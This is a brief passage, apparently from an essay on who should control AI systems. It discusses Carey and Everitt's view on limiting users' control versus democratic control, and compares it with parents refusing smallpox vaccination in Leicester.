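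No threshold protects a district from a majority that is wrong. Carey and Everitt accept that people may make harmful requests and designers will sometimes have to limit users' control. They think control by a democratic process would be better, though it could also produce harmful requests. The case for a right to refuse is strongest when the people who refuse bear the consequences. In Leicester, parents refused, but many of those at risk from smallpox were their infants.
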